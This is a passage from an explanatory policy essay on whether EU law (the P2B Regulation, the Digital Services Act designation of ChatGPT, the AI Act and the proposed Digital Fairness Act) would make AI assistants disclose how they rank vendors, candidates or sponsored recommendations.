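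Outsiders should be able to check whatever default a developer chooses. Forethought suggests asking whether two people who read a rule would agree on which answers complied. "Weigh cost and quality sensibly" would fail this test, while "mention any assumption that could reverse the recommendation" would do much better. Forethought also warns that a rule the model can't follow may become a "fake guardrail", which reassures the public without protecting anyone.

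### What EU law requires

European Union law already makes some companies explain their rankings. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019) covers online marketplaces and search engines that connect businesses with consumers. According to Better Regulation's *Article 5 Ranking*, a marketplace must state in its terms and conditions the main parameters that determine its ranking and the reasons for their relative importance. A search engine must publish a plain-language description of its main parameters. Both must also explain any way of paying for a better position, but neither has to reveal information that would let someone harm consumers by manipulating the results.

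For a model, the equivalent might be "price counts most, followed by customer rating", which is much vaguer than a weight but would still be useful to a buyer.

The regulation's definitions fit AI assistants poorly. Göhsl (2026) explains in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that a marketplace under the regulation must have a contract with both the seller and the consumer. A shopping agent can visit a retailer's website and buy something for its user without a contract between the agent's provider and the retailer. A chatbot that answers without referring to websites may not count as a search engine either. And because the regulation concerns sales to consumers, it wouldn't help a company choosing a vendor for its own business.

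The regulation is still in force, but in November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed repealing it. National governments negotiate such proposals in the Council of the EU. In April 2026 the Council's presidency suggested keeping the ranking article in force indefinitely, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). A June note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), kept that compromise and added a review every three years. The Council agreed its negotiating position on the whole package on October 21, but the European Parliament had not yet adopted one, as Rijo reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026).

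#### ChatGPT as a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online services. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated, Hajdari reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued in February that a service can be a search engine even if it writes an answer instead of returning a list of links.

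The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" because it can search the web but doesn't always do so. The new duties may therefore cover the vendor recommendation if the company tells ChatGPT to find vendors online, which makes it act as a search engine, but not if the company pastes in three offers and no search takes place. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but this remains unsettled.

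From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce broad risks, such as harm to minors, elections, health and fundamental rights. That doesn't amount to publishing how ChatGPT weighs price against quality. The Act separately requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, but the Commission has classified ChatGPT as a search engine.

The rules on access may be more useful. Approved researchers will be able to request data to study systemic risks, and other researchers will have a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using its approved access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. OpenAI will also have to publish a repository of the ads it shows. That will help people study labelled advertising, but it probably won't show when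 a commission has changed an ordinary recommendation.

#### Job applicants and consumers

The EU's AI Act treats systems intended for selecting job candidates as high-risk. Article 26(11) requires an employer to tell applicants that it uses one, and the Act gives people a right to an explanation of the main elements of some decisions that seriously affect them. An applicant might learn from the explanation that a lack of experience counted against them, but not how much it counted compared with a missing skill.

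These duties are owed to the applicant rather than the employer, who is the model's principal and may not know the weights either. A general chatbot is a harder case than a dedicated hiring tool, because the Act classifies a system by its intended purpose. An employer that adapts a chatbot to screen applicants may take on additional duties.

The starting dates have also changed. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* reports that a May 2026 deal set fixed dates for Article 26(11) to apply, and SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists employment among the areas the new timetable covers. The amendments came into force on July 27, according to Digital Policy Alert.

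Consumer law is the most natural place for rules on sponsored recommendations. The current directive on unfair commercial practices covers misleading omissions, which could well include hiding a commission from a shopper. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on November 11, proposes replacing the directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would add nearly twenty obligations, but Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well where AI agents are involved.

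The proposal covers only dealings between businesses and consumers, so a company choosing between Vendor 1 and Vendor 2 would have to rely mostly on its contract with the deployer. The company could ask for notice of commissions, system prompt changes and model updates, and for permission to run its own tests. A large hospital group might get those terms, but a small shop using a free chatbot almost certainly won't.
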